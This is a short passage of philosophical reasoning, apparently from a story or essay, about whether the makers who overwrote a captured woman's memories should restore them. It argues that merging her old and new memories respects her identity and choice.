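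Restoring those memories is also risky. If the makers replaced the villager's mind with a copy of the earlier one, they would be removing her memories and attachments without asking, as they did to the original woman. She would lose her love for a daughter she believes is hers. On the theories of personal identity that made the capture close to killing, this would be close to killing too. The makers should therefore add the old memories to the new ones, so that one woman remembers both her life outside and her Thursday in the village. She would know which childhood was real and who the girl at breakfast was, and could decide for herself where to go next.
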